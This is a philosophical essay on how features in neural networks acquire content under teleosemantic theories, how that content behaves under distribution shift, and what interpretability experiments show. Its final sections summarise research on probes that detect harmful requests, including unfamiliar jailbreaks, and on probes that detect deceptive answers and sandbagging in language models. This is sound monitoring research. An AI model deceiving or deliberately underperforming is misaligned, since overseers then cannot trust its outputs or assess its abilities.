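Several conditions may have been present whenever a consumer succeeded, and a theory that fixes content by use then has to choose between them. Martínez imagines a creature called Democritus with an inherited mechanism that switches on near anything orange and round and makes him eat it. Most such things around him are peaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he eats 90 peaches, each of which adds 10 units of fitness, and 10 other orange things, each of which costs him 1 unit. The total can be calculated in two ways:

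- If the mechanism detects peaches, it has 90 hits and 10 false alarms, and the total is 90 × 10 − 10 × 1 = 890.
- If it detects orange round things, it has 100 hits worth 8.9 on average, and the total is 100 × 8.9 = 890.

Selection depends on the total, so it favours neither description. Other candidates are closer to the sense organs, such as patterns on the retina, or closer to the benefit, such as poison-free peaches with no predator nearby.

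Millikan has tried to use local information to exclude the more demanding candidates for a representation's content. A male hoverfly darts after small moving shadows, many of which come from females. Karen Neander objected that the chase leads to offspring only if the female is fertile and lives long enough to reproduce, so Millikan's theory seems to make these facts part of the content. Millikan answered in 2009 that the system producing a representation must have a normal way of making it correspond to what it represents. The male's visual system isn't sensitive to any natural sign of fertility, so fertility cannot be part of the content.

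Martínez replies that the detector carries information about fertility after all. Suppose that 20% of the things that fly past a male are females, that 80% of females are fertile, and that the detector fires for 90% of females, whether fertile or not, and for 10% of everything else. The probability that a passing object is a fertile female is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. When the detector fires, the probability rises to

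(0.16 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.55.

There is also a reason most females remain fertile from one generation to the next, so the correlation appears to meet Millikan's own definition.

Millikan pointed out in 2004 that a female has a 0.8 probability of being fertile whether or not the detector fires. Martínez answers that the firing does make a fertile female more likely if we assume only that the object is a hoverfly, and he finds no principled reason to restrict the comparison to females, as she does. Her restriction also seems to exclude too much. If we considered only objects that cast a shadow of the right shape and speed, the firing wouldn't make a female any more likely, so the detector would carry information only about shadows.

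Martínez reports that Millikan suggested in correspondence that she could accept "fertile female" as the content and stop there. He thinks the same reasoning extends the content to "fertile female that will survive to reproduce", since there is also a reason why most fertile females do.

Peaches are orange, round and nourishing because peaches with these properties give rise to more peaches with them. Philosophers call such a group of properties, together with the process that keeps them together, a homeostatic property cluster. Martínez's own solution is to take the whole cluster as the content instead of choosing between the properties, so Democritus's mechanism represents peaches. Bergman argues that some representations may really be indeterminate, much as some words are vague, and that teleosemantics could survive this.

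### The pointed-ear feature on both accounts

In the classifier, the earlier layers produce the pointed-ear feature and the later layers consume it. Suppose the later layers respond to the feature only by raising the score for "cat". During training, this reduced the error when the label was "cat" and increased it when the label was "dog". On Millikan's account, the feature therefore represents a cat, or at least an image that people would label as one, and it misrepresents the husky.

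If content depended on what the earlier layers are most sensitive to, the feature would represent pointed ears. Its response to the husky would then be correct, and the error would come from how the later layers used it. Neander favours this kind of content for perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she and Peter Schulte argue that it fits the science of vision better, because scientists hold that the brain represents visible surfaces before it represents anything invisible.

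Shea's infotel-semantics agrees with Millikan about this feature, since its activation makes a cat more likely for a natural reason. Another feature might respond to an odd number of white pixels and match the labels of ten training photographs by chance. Shea's theory gives that feature no content about cats in general, because the match has no natural reason that extends to other cats. Millikan's theory might give it that content, because raising the score for "cat" worked whenever the label was "cat", so the later layers' success condition is the same as before. But Millikan might well agree with Shea, because the earlier layers have no normal way of making the feature correspond to cats.

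A feature that responds to Mount Sinai's metal token is a harder case for Millikan, and it resembles one that Paul Pietroski invented in 1992. In his example, creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the sensation and climb a hill each morning to see red things, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red. But the kimu's survival depended on avoiding snorf, and Millikan accepts that on her theory the state represents that there are fewer snorf this way.

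By the same reasoning, if the later layers of a network trained on the pooled X-rays use the token feature to raise the score for pneumonia, the feature represents pneumonia, or a positive label. A doctor would also want to know that the network was responding to a piece of metal. Millikan's account allows for this, because it distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. But a researcher who reported only what the feature represents would leave out that the metal causes it, which is more worrying.

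In a large network, later layers may use one feature for several purposes. Suppose the classifier also recognises foxes, that the pointed-ear feature raises the scores for both "cat" and "fox", and that other features decide between them. The successes then involve two kinds of animal that have pointed ears in common. Having several consumers seems to make the feature's content more definite here, and it brings Millikan's verdict closer to Neander's, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that several consumers could make a representation ambiguous.

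### Is gradient descent selection?

On Millikan's theory, a feature can have a function only if training is a suitable kind of selection. Natural selection acts on a population of varying members, and the more successful ones leave more copies. Engineers usually train a single network by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Gradient descent does not copy successful variants or remove unsuccessful ones.

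Consider the weight w that connects the pointed-ear feature to the score for "cat", and ignore all the other features. Let a be 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it is not, and let y be 1 when the label is "cat" and 0 when it is "dog". The network gives the image the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wa)) of being a cat. With the usual measure of error, each image changes the weight as follows, where η is a small step size:

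new w = w + η(y − p)a.

In 100 training images, half of cats and half of dogs, the feature is active for 45 cats and 5 dogs. If w starts at 0, then p is 0.5, so each of these cats raises the weight by 0.5η and each of the dogs lowers it by the same amount. The net change is an increase of 20η. The weight stops growing when the two effects balance:

45(1 − p) = 5p, so p = 0.9 and w = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

The connection is positive because raising the score for "cat" reduced the error more often than it increased it. This fits the philosopher Larry Wright's analysis, on which X has the function Z if Z results from X and X is there because it does Z. But an effect can sustain its own cause without being its function. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip lets the current flow and persists because it does so. Wright conceded that, on his original analysis,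 letting the current flow is the function of the grip.

Justin Garson proposed in 2011 that a process can count as selection without copying anything, as long as it retains some items and not others because of their effects. He was thinking of how experience preserves some connections between neurons. Gradient descent resembles this in some respects. A network starts with many random connections, and training strengthens those that help. Engineers often also shrink every weight slightly at each step. At 0.01% per step, a weight that receives no other adjustment falls to about 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps (0.9999^10,000), so a connection must stay useful to survive.

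However, the alternatives in gradient descent are mostly hypothetical. The calculation shows how a slightly different network would have performed, but that network never existed. Someone who thinks selection requires actual competitors could reasonably deny that gradient descent is a form of selection. But the weights helped produce the network's actual answers, and the errors in those answers led to changes in the weights. This makes gradient descent more like an animal learning from its mistakes than like evolution. Millikan allows learning to give rise to functions, and Shea lists learning with feedback alongside natural selection as a source of them.

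Training also shapes the producer and the consumer together. The correction that reaches the earlier layers through this connection is proportional to (y − p)w. If w is 0, the later layers do not use the feature for this score, and the earlier layers receive no correction through it. Once w is positive, training makes the earlier layers activate the feature more strongly for images labelled "cat" and less strongly for the rest. Training thus adapts the earlier layers to how the later layers use the feature, much as Millikan requires.

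On Millikan's theory, networks could have functions even if gradient descent is not a form of selection. Millikan explains in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that some devices derive their functions from the devices that produce them. Engineers have copied and kept training programs because they reduce error, so the networks these programs produce could derive the function of giving answers with little error. In *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, Martínez (2010) doubts that products inherit functions in this way. He thinks that if a bee's dance leads to a place without nectar, the mechanism that produced the dance should have done otherwise, but the dance itself was not supposed to do anything different. He concludes that content can rest on the function of the producer alone. On either view, finding out what a particular feature contributes would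 still require studying the network.

### Testing whether a network uses a feature

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things researchers mean when they say that a system represents something. In the least demanding sense, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. In the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a form that some mechanism could read. In the most demanding sense, the system must use the state.

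A probe can show only that a simple classifier can extract the information. Baker and colleagues mention a network trained only to categorise objects. Probes could decode an object's pose from the network's intermediate layers, but not from its input or output. This doesn't show whether the later layers used the pose for anything.

Researchers can test for use by changing the internal state and observing what happens. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area, part of the human brain, makes people see face-like images, and damage to the area impairs their ability to recognise faces while sparing other visual abilities. Similarly, when Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations so that a square appeared to hold a disc of the other colour, the model's choice of moves changed to suit the altered board.

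When w = ln 9, switching on the pointed-ear feature multiplies the classifier's odds for "cat" by nine. This shows that the later layers use the feature, but the result would be the same whether it represents cats or pointed ears. Biologists have the same difficulty with frogs. Baker and colleagues note that scientists have known for decades which brain area responds to moving dark spots and controls the frog's attack on prey, but still disagree about what its activity represents.

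Changing the input can narrow down which properties a system responds to. In some studies, frogs behaved the same way toward cardboard cutouts with the general shape and movement of worms as they did toward worms, which suggests that they rely only on the properties the two share. With the classifier, researchers could cover the animals' ears or edit pointed ears onto dogs to find out what the earlier layers respond to. But Millikan and Neander could agree on all the results and still disagree about the content, just as they do about a frog that snaps at cardboard.

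Many language models learn only from text, which raises the further question of whether their activations can represent the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses evidence that the similarities between a model's activations for colour words partly match the similarities between the colours. In other models, activity along certain directions follows the order of historical events. Williams argues that such correspondences are too common to establish representation by themselves. They might be coincidental, or the activations might match the structure of the text, which matches the world. A correspondence helps to fix content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task.

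This suggests a stricter test than switching a feature on or off. Researchers could shift the activation for an event along the time direction, as if the event had happened thirty years later, and check whether the model now places it after events that it used to place later. They could then gradually distort the whole ordering. If the model's mistakes about dates grew with the distortion, that would be good evidence that its success depends on the correspondence. It might still be unclear whether the correspondence that matters is with the events or with what people write about them.

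Experiments on a finished network also can't establish how it came to use a feature. A network whose weights were set by hand to the same values would respond to every intervention in the same way, but it would have no history of training to give its features functions. Engineers can study that history more directly than biologists can study the ancestors of frogs, because they often save copies of a network during training, along with the data. They could change the pointed-ear feature in each copy, find out when the later layers began to use it, and check which images it then helped the network label correctly.

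## What happens to a feature's content when the distribution shifts?

Suppose a network classifies photographs of rural places by whether cows live there, even if none are in view. One of its features fires whenever a photograph shows pasture, and later layers respond by raising the score for "cow". *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) discusses a similar case, Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the link between the background and the kind of bird varies between environments.

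Machine-learning researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the internal item the vehicle, to distinguish it from its content. When the data shift and nobody retrains the network, the weights don't change, so the vehicle stays the same and still fires on pasture. But its firing may no longer indicate what it used to, and philosophers disagree about whether its content changes too.

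### When cows become rare

Suppose that cows live in half of the places in the training photographs. The feature fires on 90% of the photographs of places with cows and on 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 photographs, it therefore fires on 450 with cows and 50 without, so

P(cow | feature) = 450/500 = 0.9.

The engineers then use the network in a region where cows live in only 5% of places. This is a label shift, so places with cows look just as they did before, and so do places without them. Out of 1,000 photographs from the new region, the feature fires on 45 with cows and 95 without, so

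P(cow | feature) = 45/140 ≈ 0.32.

If the network outputs "cow" whenever the feature fires, it still classifies 90% of the photographs correctly (45 of the 50 places with cows and 855 of the 950 without). But about two thirds of its "cow" outputs are now wrong, and a network that always output "no cow" would be right 95% of the time.

Whether the feature has lost information depends on how information is defined. In Millikan's terms, its strength as a sign of cows has fallen from 0.9 to 0.32. Since she sets no minimum strength, the 45 firings in places with cows can still be signs of cows. On a probability-raising definition, the feature may even seem to have improved, because cows are now more than six times as likely when it fires as they are overall (0.32 against 0.05). In training, they were less than twice as likely.

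*Representation in large language models* (2025) measures information by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and counts any amount above zero as information. Here mutual information falls from 0.53 bits in training to 0.12 bits in the new region. But there is also less uncertainty about cows to remove, 0.29 bits instead of 1 bit, because cows are so rare in the new region that guessing "no cow" is usually right.

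Engineers can use what stays fixed in a label shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes how to estimate the new proportions of the labels from a classifier's outputs alone. If s is the share of places with cows, the feature should fire on a fraction 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) of the photographs. It fires on 14% of them, so s must be 0.05. The engineers need no new labels for this, but they have to assume that nothing else has changed.

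### When the mix of pastures changes

Now suppose that the engineers had used a different training collection. Of the photographs that make the feature fire, 90% show lowland pasture, where the probability of cows is 0.95. The other 10% show hill pasture, where it is 0.05 because farmers keep sheep on nearly all of it. In training,

P(cow | feature) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

In the region where the engineers use the network, the mix is 20% lowland and 80% hill pasture, so

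P(cow | feature) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23.

This is a covariate shift, because each kind of pasture is as likely to have cows as before and only the share of photographs showing each kind has changed. *Contextures* (2025) calls a covariate shift a subpopulation shift when every kind of input in the new data also appeared in the training data. A move from photographs to cartoons would instead introduce a kind of input that the training data lacked.

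The correlation can even reverse. Suppose the rest of the photographs in both collections show farmyards, and 30% of these belong to farms with cows. In training, cows were much more likely where the feature fired than in a farmyard (0.86 against 0.30). In the new region they are less likely (0.23 against 0.30), so the feature is now weak evidence against cows, even though each kind of place is as likely to have them as before.

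The photographs still contain enough information to tell the hills from the lowlands. If another feature responded to heather or dry-stone walls, the later layers could use the right figure for each region, like the cat that notices whether there are houses nearby. On Shea's definition, the lowlands seem to be a region where the feature correlates with cows for a single reason, both before and after the shift. In the hills, its firing is a sign of sheep, just as tracks that are signs of quail in one wood are signs of pheasants in the next.

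### When pasture no longer goes with cows

In a concept shift, P(cow | image) changes. Suppose a disease leads farmers to sell most of their herds and cut the grass for hay. The photographs look the same as before, but only 5% of the places have cows, whether or not they have pasture. The mutual information between the feature and cows is then zero. The feature may still fire on a photograph of a pasture where cows live, but on Millikan's account even this firing doesn't seem to be a sign of cows, unless we count cases from before the disease.

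The labels can change instead of the farms. The engineers might decide that "cow" should cover only dairy cows, then use the network where farmers keep beef cattle. The network's measured accuracy could fall as far as it did after the disease. But the feature would correlate with cattle as reliably as before, because only the answer the engineers want would have changed.

### Four readings of a firing on empty pasture

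After the label shift, the feature fires on 95 photographs of pasture without cows. Whether these firings are errors depends on what the feature represents.

| Reading | 45 firings on pasture with cows | 95 firings on pasture without cows |
|---|---|---|
| It only carries natural information | Signs of cows | Not signs of cows, but not errors either |
| It represents cows | True | False |
| It represents pasture | True | True, though the network's answer is wrong |
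| Its content is indeterminate | True on every candidate content | True on some candidates and false on others |

The information reading accurately describes what the feature is good for in each region, but it doesn't allow for mistakes. If we added content by saying that a feature represents whatever its firing currently makes probable, that content would depend on local farming. The same feature would represent cows in the lowlands and sheep in the hills, and the engineers could correct an error just by moving the network to a place where its answer was usually right.

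Millikan's theory supports the cow reading, because the later layers' response to the feature reduced training error when cows were present. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) describes errors on such a theory as departures from the precedent that a representation's ancestors set when they succeeded.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes a similar judgement about a network that almost implements an algorithm for comparing shapes but treats two different inputs as the same. The paper finds it natural to say that part of the network misrepresents the inputs as the same, and suggests that this may help to explain the wrong output. On the cow reading, however, the feature would be wrong 95% of the time it fires after the disease, and knowing that it represents cows would be little help in predicting when it will fire.

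The pasture reading is much better for prediction. It also fits the fact that the network itself hasn't changed, since the feature still responds to pasture and only the inference from pasture to cows fails. But it doesn't explain why training connected the later layers to this feature, which was useful only because there were cows on the pastures. It also needs a principled limit on redescribing the feature's content. If the feature fires on a golf course, one could say it represents short grass, and if it fires on a green carpet, a green texture. Dretske warned in 1988 that unless it is settled what a state is supposed to indicate, one can excuse any error by changing the answer.

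On Bergman's view, the pasture feature may have several candidate contents, such as cows, pasture and lowland pasture. The theory still allows for misrepresentation, because a firing on a photograph of the open sea would be an error on every candidate. In training, only 10% of firings were on photographs that contained cows without pasture or pasture without cows. In the new region the figure is 68%, but having more such cases doesn't show which candidate was right.

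The drawback is that we can't say whether the 95 firings are errors. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that this drawback is avoidable and develops an explanation-based version of teleosemantics meant to assign a determinate content.

### Errors that come from the environment

A feature may represent cows even if it is wrong most of the time. Millikan argues that we should expect cognition to fail often. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, she explains that mechanisms that guide behaviour are especially likely to fail because they depend on the world outside the animal. A body can keep blood circulating fairly reliably, but it can't make sure that prey will be where the animal pounces. When an animal misidentifies something or forms a false belief, its inner systems are often in good order, and "it is, as it were, the world that fails us". Many such failures do little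 harm because the animal can try again, and predators typically miss many times for each success.

A mechanism can fail often and still have its function, as sperm do even though few reach an egg. Bar-On reports that Millikan later divided failures into internal ones, which come from a defect in the mechanism, and external ones, which come from unfavorable conditions in the environment. Millikan thinks most cognitive failures are external.

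The same distinction applies to the network. If a damaged file altered its weights and the pasture feature began firing on the sea, the failure would be internal. On the cow reading, the errors after the label shift are external, because nothing is wrong with the network. If it were taken back to the region where the engineers collected the training photographs, nine out of ten of its reports of cows would be right again, which would not be true of a network with damaged weights. External failures also occurred in training, where one firing in ten was on pasture without cows, and they did not prevent the feature from acquiring its function.

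This makes the cow reading less strange, but it doesn't give us a reason to prefer that reading to the pasture reading. If the feature represents pasture, there is no failure to attribute to the environment.

Millikan's point also does not show that the network is safe to use. A predator that misses its prey usually gets another chance, and many animals learn from their mistakes. A network with fixed weights can't learn from its errors, so it would classify every empty pasture in the region as containing cows. These errors could also harm its users far more than a missed meal harms a predator.

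### Buckner's forward-looking theory

Cameron Buckner thinks this ability to learn from mistakes should help determine content. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) begins with a difficulty in Dretske's later view, on which a state represents what learning recruited it to indicate. If indication requires a perfect correlation during learning, the learner can't make mistakes until learning is over, which is unrealistic. If an imperfect correlation is enough, there are too many candidates for what the state represents.

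Buckner's solution is that a representation's content in a given environment is the property that error-correcting learning would most probably bring it to indicate better, "if it is revised at all". Buckner's example is a three-year-old who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities do not show that she made a mistake. But like most children she will learn to distinguish them, so her representation is already of cats.

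By contrast, a frog that never stops snapping at pellets, no matter how often they turn out not to be flies, does not learn from its errors. Buckner allows that its internal state may have a simpler kind of content, but not the kind that depends on such learning.

The learner must detect its own errors. Buckner's main example is a model by the neuroscientists Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The model predicts its next inputs from its present ones and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. If such a system classifies a plastic decoy as a duck, it predicts quacking and feathers but receives neither. It may then give more weight to quacking in future, without anyone telling it that the decoy is not a duck.

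Buckner does not base the theory on supervised learning, because the person who labels a photograph "cow" has already settled what counts as a correct response, which is what a theory of content is supposed to explain. On this theory, a classifier with fixed weights has no forward-looking content, and training it with labels would not be enough to give it any. Buckner also assigns such content to whole agents, so applying the theory to one feature of a classifier would extend it considerably.

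A hypothetical robot illustrates what the theory implies about shifts. It wanders through farmland and constantly predicts what its camera and microphone will pick up next. When its pasture feature fires, the robot expects mooing and large moving animals. In the lowlands, it sometimes comes to an empty pasture and its predictions fail. It could predict better if the feature also responded to hoofprints and full water troughs, and learning would tend to change the feature in that way. If so, the feature already represents cows, and its firing on an empty pasture is a mistake that the robot can learn from.

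In a region with no cows, no change to the feature could make it better at indicating cows there. The robot would probably stop expecting to hear mooing, and the feature would come to indicate pasture, or perhaps sheep. On Buckner's definition, it seems the content could therefore change as soon as the robot entered this region, before it had learned anything there. We could avoid this by counting every environment where the robot is likely to spend time, but then we would have to decide how far to extend the class, which is the reference class problem again.

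Millikan's theory does not have this consequence, because it bases content on the past, which crossing a border does not change. But it implies that a feature can still represent cows even when no amount of experience would make it better at finding them. Buckner rejects this and holds that content should not exceed what the agent could learn to discriminate.

The theory also helps explain why a shift can matter so much to a learner. Buckner describes two pressures on the model of the hippocampus. It has to distinguish inputs that predict different outcomes, but it has few internal units, so it tends to merge inputs that predict the same outcomes. The psychologist William James noticed both effects. He found that practice made the slight differences between claret and Burgundy seem large, and he doubted that we would distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet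 things cold. If every pasture had cows and every cow lived on pasture, a robot under these pressures would have no reason to represent cows and pasture separately until it encountered an empty pasture. Buckner allows that further learning can then split one representation into two.

The theory is also attractive because it suggests experiments. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner trained ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that they had watched an experimenter hide. Later the ravens hid their own food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They guarded the food as they did when another raven could see them, although no raven was in view. Buckner concludes that ravens represent seeing, and not just the direction of another bird's gaze.

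One could let the robot discover that many pastures are empty and that cows often wear bells. If the feature then began to fire in response to bells in a barn, that would support the cow reading. But a defender of the pasture reading could reply that the feature used to represent pasture, and that the new experience changed its content instead of revealing it.

### When retraining gives a feature new content

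Engineers can also respond to a shift by training the classifier further. When a task changes gradually, Dive into Deep Learning recommends keeping the existing weights and making a few updates with new data. To work out what this does to the pasture feature, suppose that it is the only feature the later layers use, and that the network gives the probability of cows as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(b + wa))),

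where a is 1 if the feature fires and otherwise 0, w is the weight of its connection, and b sets the score when it is silent. If training continues until p matches the actual frequencies, the values are as follows.

| Shift | b before | b after retraining | w before | w after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | −2.2 | −5.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Covariate shift | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.7 | −0.4 |

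Retraining after a label shift leaves w unchanged, because w depends only on how often the feature fires for places with and without cows, and a label shift doesn't alter those rates. The network lowers b because cows are rarer, but it still gives a firing the same weight as evidence for them. Neither the feature nor the way the later layers use it has changed, so Millikan's account gives no reason to think its content has.

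In the covariate shift with the hills and farmyards, w becomes negative. The later layers now lower the score for "cow" when the feature fires, although the earlier layers respond to pasture as before. On the pasture reading, the content is the same. But if the consumer determines content, as David Papineau also argues in *Teleosemantics*, the content seems to change, and the retrained feature represents that there are no cows.

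Engineers could go further and train a new final layer to report sheep, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) analyses a simplified model of this kind. A fixed encoder turns the input x into internal activations φ(x), and training adjusts only the matrix W that turns these into scores, Wφ(x). More broadly, the paper finds that further training can suppress a behaviour quickly while the internal representations drift slowly. If the consumer determines a feature's content, that content could also change quickly, and someone who looked only at which inputs activate the feature would not notice.

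It is harder to say when the pasture feature would begin to represent sheep. One answer draws on Millikan's notion of relational functions. A copying machine has the function of matching whatever someone puts into it, so when it receives a new pattern, it immediately has the function of producing that pattern, even if no machine has copied it before. If a training program has the function of fitting the network to whatever labels engineers supply, the network may acquire the function of reporting sheep as soon as the sheep labels arrive.

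Another answer requires some history of success. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person that forms by chance and so has no evolutionary history. Following Shea, the paper says that Swampman's internal states can acquire content once it has learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure. This seems a better answer for individual features. At the first update, the sheep labels do not explain anything about how the later layers use the pasture feature. After many updates they do, because the connection got its weight by helping the network report sheep.

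There may be no exact moment at which this happens. Bar-On's notes describe how Millikan treats a similar case, in which Oscar unknowingly moves from Earth to a planet where a different liquid looks and behaves like water. After some time, his stored information about "water" comes from both liquids. Millikan thinks the mental item he uses has become equivocal, and that there is no point in asking exactly when.

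The contribution of old training to a weight can fade just as gradually. If engineers shrink every weight by 0.01% at each step, only 0.7% of an old update's direct contribution remains after 50,000 steps, though its indirect effects can last longer. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared networks with different training histories after 50,000 shared updates. They were almost equally accurate (98.5% and 98.3%) and disagreed on only about 3% of predictions. But the measured difference between their internal representations had not shrunk: it was 0.15 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.19 after 50,000. A feature's response may therefore still depend partly on old training long after the feature has acquired a new function.

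The covariate shift provides one natural boundary, because w has to pass through zero as it moves from 2.7 to −0.4. At zero, the later layers don't use the feature to report cows, so on Millikan's account it has no consumer through which it could represent them. Any content the feature then gains through this connection comes from the retraining.

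## What do experiments show about features on shifted data?

The pasture feature is an invented example, but researchers have tested many real networks on data unlike their training data, and performance usually falls. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, evaluated more than 100,000 models on 60 distribution shifts and found that even small changes in the data led to large drops. In most cases, a model's accuracy on the original benchmark linearly predicted its accuracy on the new data.

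These figures describe only what networks output. Inside the network, a drop in accuracy can have several causes, and three of them are easy to confuse:

- The feature fires on different things. The pasture feature might fire on golf courses in the new photographs, or stay silent on pasture under snow.
- The probe that a researcher uses to read the network stops working, although the activations still contain the information.
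- The feature fires on the same things as before, but the network's response to it no longer succeeds. This is what happened when cows became rare.

Researchers can tell these apart by comparing the inputs that activate the feature in each dataset, training a fresh probe on the new data, and checking whether the network's response to the feature still leads to the right answer. They also have to rule out that the new data contain less information about the thing in question.

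### One neuron, several patterns

An early warning came from a study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) passed 624,712 sentences through the model from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They picked neurons from the final layer and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

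In the Quora collection, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have formed a clear but mistaken idea of what the neuron responds to.

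To check that they weren't imagining patterns, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a random sample or the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random samples. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in activation space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets.

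BERT's weights were the same throughout, so the neuron had not changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the result by the geometry of the activations. The four collections occupy separate regions, and sentences close together tend to resemble one another. Latitude works in a similar way. The northernmost towns in Italy are mostly German-speaking and lie in the Alps, while the northernmost towns in Norway are fishing ports on the Arctic coast. North is the same direction in both countries, but someone who saw only the Italian towns might think latitude measured altitude.

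Some patterns did hold across collections. Within each collection, about a quarter of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more common or rarer as the neuron's activation rose. The trend ran the same way in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia sets for 5.9% of pairs, compared with about 3% expected if the two collections were unrelated. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish global concept directions, which keep their meaning everywhere, from dataset-level ones, which have it only in one region.

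In Millikan's terms, strong activation of neuron 221 seems to be a sign of a question about a song in one domain and of a dated event in another.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, so researchers have looked for better units of analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent each activation of the first as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a latent, ideally responds to one recognisable thing. Researchers usually have a language model label each latent based on the text that activates it.

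Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested latents on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For eight tasks they also made shifted test sets, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary probes on the full activations usually transferred better to these sets than probes built from latents, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

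A single latent, whose label mentioned living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They also tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one.

Here the label was broader than what the latent responds to. The researchers also considered whether their probes relied on accidental correlations, since one latent in the living-room probe responded to text about scientific experiments. For each of three tasks, they had another model rank eight latents by relevance, then removed the less relevant ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, far less than the shift had lowered it. The main problem therefore seems to be that relevant latents did not fire on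 inputs that fit their labels.

Other features respond to a much wider range of inputs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reaches its highest activations only for that bridge. Another feature responds to descriptions of eyes, to the colon in a typed smiling face, and to code that draws eyes. These examples show that features can transfer across very different kinds of input, but not how common this is, because researchers tend to publish the most striking cases.

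The dictionary can also lose information that is present in the network. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful requests. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capitals. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these new prompts. Probes limited to about 20 dictionary latents did very well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new prompts.

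To find out why, Smith and colleagues trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored only 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the new prompts. The network's information about harmful intent had transferred almost perfectly, but the autoencoder's reconstructions had lost some of it. A commenter in the online discussion *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* interprets such results more favourably, suggesting that latents may capture the categories a model uses instead of the ones researchers want.

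The near-perfect transfer also depended on careful data preparation. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a question mark indicated harmlessness, just as a hospital's markings indicated pneumonia in the pooled X-rays. The researchers noticed this because one of the most useful latents responded to question marks, and they removed such differences before training the final probes.

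On other tasks, neither method is reliably better. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether features that detect answerable questions carried over to four new datasets. Ordinary probes did better than the autoencoder features within a dataset, but both transferred well to some datasets and poorly to others.

### Probes that fail while the information remains

A probe can fail on new data because it relied on the wrong part of the activations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has one feature that fires on 90% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones in any dataset. Another feature responds to theatrical wording, which occurs in all the deceptive answers in the training set and none of the honest ones. A probe trained on that set will rely almost entirely on the second feature. On new data where wording is unrelated to honesty, its AUC will drop from 1 to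 0.5, though a probe that used the first feature would still score 0.9.

Something like this appears to have happened in an experiment with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes to detect deception in role-playing scenarios, then tested them on two sets of insider-trading scenarios and one on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. For comparison, they also trained probes directly on each of the new datasets. The AUCs were as follows.

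| Test data | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (report) | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading (confirm) | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The right-hand column shows that the activations still distinguished deceptive answers from honest ones. Yoo and Skapars then divided the role-play activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. They found that a probe limited to about 14 well-chosen components, with weights fitted only to role-play, could still score 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging.

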